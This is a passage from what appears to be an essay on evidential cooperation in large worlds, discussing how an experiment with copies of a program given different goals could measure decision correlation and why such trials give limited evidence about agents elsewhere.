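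Evidential cooperation in large worlds depends less on that distance than on how influence over agents with other values compares with influence over agents who share one's own. An experimenter could get some evidence on this by giving copies of a program different goals and leaving the rest unchanged. If d were 0.6 for pairs with the same goal and 0.45 for pairs with different goals, the ratio would be 0.75. A ratio near zero would support DiGiovanni's expectation that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, at least for that program. A ratio near 1 would be weaker evidence against it, because the experimenter deliberately kept the copies' way of deciding the same. Elsewhere in the universe, whatever gave an agent other goals may also have given it another way of deciding, and trials with copies can't show how often that happens.
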